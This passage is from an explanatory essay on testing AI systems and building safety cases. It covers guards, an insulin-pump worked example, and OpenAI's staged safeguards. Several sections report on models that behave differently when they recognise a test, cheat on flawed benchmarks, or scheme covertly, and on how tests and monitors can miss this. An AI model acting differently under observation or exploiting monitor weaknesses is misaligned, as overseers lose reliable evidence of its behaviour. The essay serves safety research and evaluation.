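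Anthropic has published more comparable figures, based on its models' internal signals. An investigator with tools for reading those signals examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how much the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

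Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters because knowing how often a model recognises a test doesn't show how misleading the test is, as the p + d bound for software updates illustrates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts and awareness affects its choices in 43%. If it would have misbehaved in every affected case, the rate without awareness would be 44%. If awareness only replaced one harmless choice with another, the rate would still be 1%.

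### How awareness changes behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change what a model is told about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the AI safety researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

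Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one environment, but it fits the rest of that investigation. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. A tester who used only the environments built to tempt it would have concluded that the model was far more honest than its predecessors.

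Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI, and all six behaved worse in the tests. In each situation, an agent in the middle of a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide what to do.

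The gap probably arose because the models misjudged what the tests were for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would respect in real work. In an experiment, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success rate, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

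The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Peralice's sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it infers the test rewards than on whether it recognises the test. Evaluators therefore can't assume that real behaviour is worse than test results suggest, or correct every result by the same amount.

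### Three ways to narrow the gap

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of external validity, or whether results hold outside the test. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. The main responses to evaluation awareness are to make tests more realistic, look inside the model, and watch what it does in real use.

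Replaying real conversations is the best-supported way to make tests realistic. Models sometimes mistake real requests for tests, and Williams and colleagues found that they identified replayed conversations as tests about as often. They identified traditional evaluations as tests far more often.

Replays cover only situations that have already occurred. Testers have to invent others, such as a model controlling a national power grid, and a capable model may detect that they are invented. Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots. If an agent opens a file that the old model never opened, a simulator has to make up the contents, and one implausible detail could reveal the test.

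Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour by finding an internal signal associated with recognising a test and then weakening or strengthening it, much as other researchers removed the direction associated with refusal. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It also suggests that the original tests made the models look safer than they were.

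Unlike more realistic tests, this method relies on a signal that may capture only part of how the model represents its situation, and suppressing that signal may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning. Researchers find the signal by studying a sample of situations, so Arvan's objection to inferring a model's goals from its internals also applies. Misbehavior after the signal is suppressed is a clear warning, but if nothing changes, the model may be safe or the researchers may have found the wrong signal.

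Outside evaluators often can't use this method because they lack access to the model's internals. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, and gave the model's high level of evaluation awareness as one reason. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo argues that evaluators need access to internals to test for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its experience with Opus 4.6 supports the argument.

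Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests and provides far more data than any evaluation. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries to detect rising risk before a failure occurs. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also depends on data from real use, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between its tests and production.

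Monitoring usually reveals a failure only after someone has encountered it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Like any test oracle, a monitor can miss failures, and a model with information about the monitor may behave differently when monitored. How much these risks matter depends on what the model is permitted to do and what else protects its users.

Monitoring also has to start before release, since failures such as the Hugging Face break-in can happen during development. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. A limited version is under way at OpenAI, where staff from the research organisation Transluce will work on site during a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and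 reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, November 2026).

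## Safety cases and safeguards that do not depend on complete testing

A system can be acceptably safe even if nobody can test one of its components completely. Suppose a neural network flies a drone over an empty stretch of desert, and the only danger is that the drone leaves the area. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary and turn it back. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can verify both by ordinary methods. Together they keep the drone inside the area even if the network flies badly.

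Bloomfield and Rushby contrast guarding an AI component in this way with trusting it. Developers who trust the component improve it through training, fine-tuning and examination, then rely on its behaviour. Developers who guard it assume as little as possible about its behaviour and rely on simpler systems around it. Many designs fall between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work on better AI but lean towards guards, because making a network more reliable does not by itself justify claiming an upper limit on how often it fails.

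### A safety case for an insulin pump

Engineers use a safety case to set out their reasons for relying on a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case contains claims about the system and its surroundings, evidence such as measurements and proofs, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims.

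Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to set its diabetic patients' insulin doses every hour. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a fatal level, so the engineers add a limiter, a small conventional program that looks up the largest safe dose for the patient's weight and current blood sugar and blocks anything larger. Their top claim is that the pump delivers a dangerous overdose at most once in a million doses. The table shows the claims that support it.

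| Claim | Evidence | Does it come from tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes a dangerous dose at most once in 1,000 times | 3,000 cases drawn at random from the ward's records, with no dangerous proposals | Yes |
| The limiter misses at most one dangerous dose in 10,000 | A proof that the program applies its table correctly, and 30,000 dangerous doses blocked on a test bench | Partly |
| The doses in the table are safe | Clinical studies and specialists' review | Not from tests of the pump |
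| The AI and the limiter fail independently | Analysis of everything they share | Only to a small extent |
| Staff use the pump only for adults on this ward | Staff training and a check against patient records | No |

The argument is that an overdose reaches a patient only if the AI proposes it and the limiter misses it. If they fail independently, the probability is:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

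This is ten times better than the hospital needs, and nobody has tried the AI on every possible patient.

A safety case can still omit a danger. This one covers only overdoses, so a limiter that blocked every dose would satisfy the top claim while patients went without insulin. Engineers look for such gaps with hazard analysis. In one method, HAZOP, they ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Asking what would happen if the dose were absent would expose the gap here. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions such as what would happen if an output were biased, offensive or a lie.

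The hospital can also check the supporting claims while the pump is in use. If the limiter blocks more than one dose in 1,000, the claim about the AI is probably wrong, and staff can learn this before anyone is hurt. Engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators. If the hospital updates the AI, it will need new evidence about the AI and about shared failures, but the proof of the limiter's program will still hold.

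### When the AI and its guard fail together

The calculation for the pump depends on independence. The formula that holds in every case is:

P(overdose) = P(AI proposes a dangerous dose) × P(limiter misses it, given that the AI proposed it)

The bench tests measured how often the limiter missed dangerous doses that testers had chosen. The second factor concerns the dangerous doses the AI actually proposes, which may be harder to catch.

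Suppose the AI and the limiter read the same blood-sugar sensor. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the AI will propose too much insulin and the limiter will allow it. Suppose this causes one in 100 of the AI's dangerous proposals. The limiter misses all of those and one in 10,000 of the rest:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

0.001 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.00001

The pump now delivers an overdose about once in 100,000 doses, which is 100 times the rate originally calculated and ten times the rate the hospital claimed.

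| Share of the AI's dangerous proposals caused by a false reading | Overdoses that reach patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million doses |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Giving the limiter its own sensor would help, especially a sensor of a different type. But a drug in the patient's blood might disturb both sensors, so the engineers would still have to look for common causes of failure.

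Testing for independence takes as many doses as testing the whole pump. To show that the limiter misses at most one in 10,000 of the AI's real dangerous proposals, the hospital would need to see it catch 30,000 of them, by the 3/n rule. At one dangerous proposal per 1,000 doses, that would take 30 million doses. The hospital would need the same number to show directly that the pump delivers an overdose at most once in ten million doses.

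Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing cannot feasibly validate independence, although it can give modest confidence in it. For example, catching 300 real dangerous proposals in a row would show that the limiter misses no more than about 1% of such proposals, but encountering 300 of them would take 300,000 doses.

A very simple guard offers a way around this problem, because engineers may be able to argue that it has no faults at all. A faultless guard never misses, however difficult the case. Suppose the engineers are 99.9% confident that the limiter, with its own sensor, is faultless. Even if a faulty limiter would miss every dangerous dose, the probability of an overdose is at most:

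0.001 × 0.001 = 1/1,000,000

This meets the hospital's claim without assuming that the AI and a faulty limiter fail independently. Engineers need good grounds for the 99.9%, which they might find for a limiter built from a table and a comparison but not for a second neural network. They also have to allow separately for hardware failures.

### Guarding a self-driving car

The drone needs only its position and the pump needs only a few numbers, but a self-driving car has to identify what is around it. A conventional guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe according to the car's map of nearby objects. If the AI that builds the map misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving through the spot where the pedestrian is standing.

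In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, including from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car's method of combining sensor results was particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

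Engineers can instead give the guard a much simpler way to detect obstacles, such as conventional radar connected to the brakes. That guard doesn't depend on the AI's map, but it deals mainly with collisions ahead, whereas one study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems, some of which use machine learning themselves, did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Braking too readily can also be dangerous, so the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard.

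A crude safeguard can be more acceptable when different kinds of safeguards back it up. Nuclear plants, for example, have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them less frequent.

A car could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the main AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A second AI system, which treats every object as an obstacle, could change lanes early, so the emergency brake would not have to act. If the second system also fails, the brake can still act, so the safety case doesn't depend on assuming that the two AI systems fail independently. That assumption would be hard to defend, because some situations are difficult for any system. In San Francisco,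 for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

Developers can also restrict where the system operates. A shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need AI to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians. For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating domain into small pieces, each with a guard designed for it. Radar and emergency braking might suit heavy traffic, while longer-range cameras and speed reduction might suit a motorway. The car must then reliably recognise which piece it is in, but that may be simple enough to do without AI.

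A car without an assured guard may still be safe. Waymo's driving record is strong statistical evidence of this for serious crashes on the roads its cars have used. Guards matter most when a safety claim is too strict for a driving record to support.

### Testing in parts, at small scale and in simulation

An older reply to the argument against exhaustive testing is that engineers seldom test complex systems only as a whole. They also test the parts, build small versions and run simulations.

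Testing a machine's parts separately can require far fewer tests than testing them together. If a machine has ten parts with 1,000 possible inputs each, testing each part completely takes 10,000 tests, while testing every combination takes 10^30. Separate testing works if the parts affect one another only in ways that the engineers have specified and checked. The insulin pump meets this condition where the AI passes a dose to the limiter, because the limiter treats a dose of five units the same way however the AI arrived at it. Engineers can't test the network itself in parts because it has no such internal boundaries.

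Small-scale tests are useful when engineers know how to convert the results to full scale. Shipbuilders tow model hulls through tanks to measure the waves they make. A hull one twenty-fifth of full length produces the same wave pattern at one-fifth of the speed, because the matching speed varies with the square root of the length. OpenAI used a similar regularity to forecast GPT-4's average error from much smaller models. But average error can fall smoothly while a particular skill or failure appears unexpectedly, so good behavior in a small model is weak evidence that a large one will behave well.

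A simulation can replace real tests if it reproduces whatever causes the failures. Engineers can compare simulated braking with braking on a track and correct any difference, but they can't do this for an event nobody has thought to simulate, such as a pedestrian being thrown under a car. A general-purpose model may also detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently than it would in real use.

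This reply therefore works well for the guard and its connection to the AI, but much less well for the AI on its own, especially if people can use it for anything.

### Four ways to argue that a powerful model is safe

Engineers can list the hazards of an insulin pump because they know what it does and where it will be used. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every task anyone might give it. Limiting a product to one function removes some of these hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a medical advice product doesn't need to query its underlying language model about chemical weapons, so its developers can block such questions. The company that releases the language model has no fixed domain to limit it to.

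*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they consider them safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) limit the task by starting from specific catastrophes instead of every possible mistake. Developers describe the whole system and its setting, name the unacceptable outcomes, and argue that the system's parts are unlikely to cause them, first individually and then together. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit.

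They distinguish four kinds of argument. Take the danger that a model shuts down a country's power grid by hacking it.

In an **inability** argument, developers claim that the model could not do this in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. They can base the claim largely on capability tests.

A **control** argument is that the model could cause the harm if unrestricted, but existing measures, such as isolation and monitoring, prevent it. A red team has to assume that some models and users will look for the best available way to cause the harm. Multiplying failure rates, as in the pump's safety case, is unsafe here because failures aren't random when an opponent is looking for weaknesses.

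A **trustworthiness** argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. Trustworthiness here refers only to the model's own behaviour, while elsewhere it means justified confidence in the whole system. Evaluators must show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. One obstacle is inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour but are too rare to turn up in the tests, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans.

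A **deference** argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers that the model is safe. Evaluators first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers, showing that they are honest and at least as reliable as human decision-makers. This helps only if the advisers are easier to assess than the model. Evaluators could, for instance, check the advisers' verdicts on models with known faults.

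Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models became more powerful. OpenAI can no longer use the first, an inability argument, to rule out serious hacking by its Astra model, so it needs safeguards or evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 examples of safety arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

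### How the problem of exhaustive testing returns

Inability arguments look like the easiest to support with tests, but they contain a claim about every possible way of causing harm. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply them to scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

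P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

If the factors were 20%, 10% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%. Multiplying them doesn't assume independence, because the later factors are conditional on the earlier ones. But Balesni and colleagues caution that such numbers would very likely be badly calibrated at present, and they offer the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

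Developers can use an inability argument to reduce either the first factor or the last. They can argue that the model lacks the situational awareness and reasoning ability that scheming requires, or that it could not do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. In both cases, they list the necessary capabilities, choose tasks that test them, and show that the model fails those tasks.

This reasoning requires the list of capabilities to be complete. Suppose a red team identifies 20 ways to cause a certain harm, and each requires at least one ability the model lacks. If there is a 21st way that requires none of the missing abilities, the conclusion is wrong even though every test result is right. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, and suggest arguing instead that the team is about as good at finding strategies as the people or AI systems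 that might use them.

The tasks must also be complete, meaning that a model that fails them all also lacks the capability in real use. A model may fail 200 tasks because of an awkward scaffold or an unfamiliar format and succeed at the 201st. Like Dijkstra's tester, the developers are therefore trying to use a sample of cases to show that something is absent.

Developers can narrow the gap by finding a step that every route to the harm must include. If a thief can reach a vault only through one door, testing that door covers every plan. In the argument about scheming, awareness and reasoning are meant to be such steps. The argument is stronger than a list of plans if scheming does require those abilities, but someone still has to show that the tests would detect them.

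A model's failure at a task is much better evidence of inability if developers have fine-tuned it on human demonstrations than if they have only prompted it. Better scaffolds can still appear later, so Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring progress and reassessing the safety case when necessary. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions their arguments required.

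### How OpenAI has begun to use safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs, which the company was still putting into practice. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

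The dissenting report is a sensible precaution, because people who want to continue a project may overlook evidence against it. But the dissenter works for the same company. The on-site assessments add some outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as independent assessors alongside Transluce.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes defence in depth from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company uses four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

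| Stage | Use | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company relies mostly on control during research and more on trustworthiness afterwards. It says it isolates models during research because alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. The models its employees use can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation can offer much less protection at that stage. The reviews between stages therefore have to provide good evidence about the model's behaviour, which is the hardest kind of evidence to get from tests.

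The layers can also fail together, like the AI and the limiter that shared a sensor. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI assesses how easy each model is to monitor, since a model that writes out an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If training made a model's written reasoning less informative, both its alignment tests and the monitoring could become less effective.

One of the research safeguards is a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the control system becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models also stops. Railway engineers follow the same principle when they design a train to halt if its controls fail.

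Stopping a system is a sufficient safeguard only if the system is safe when stopped and people can repair any harm already done. A halted train can wait for an engineer, and a blocked insulin dose gives a nurse time to check the patient. But if a model has already sent confidential data to a stranger, stopping it will not bring the data back. Safeguards against harms like this have to act before the harmful step.
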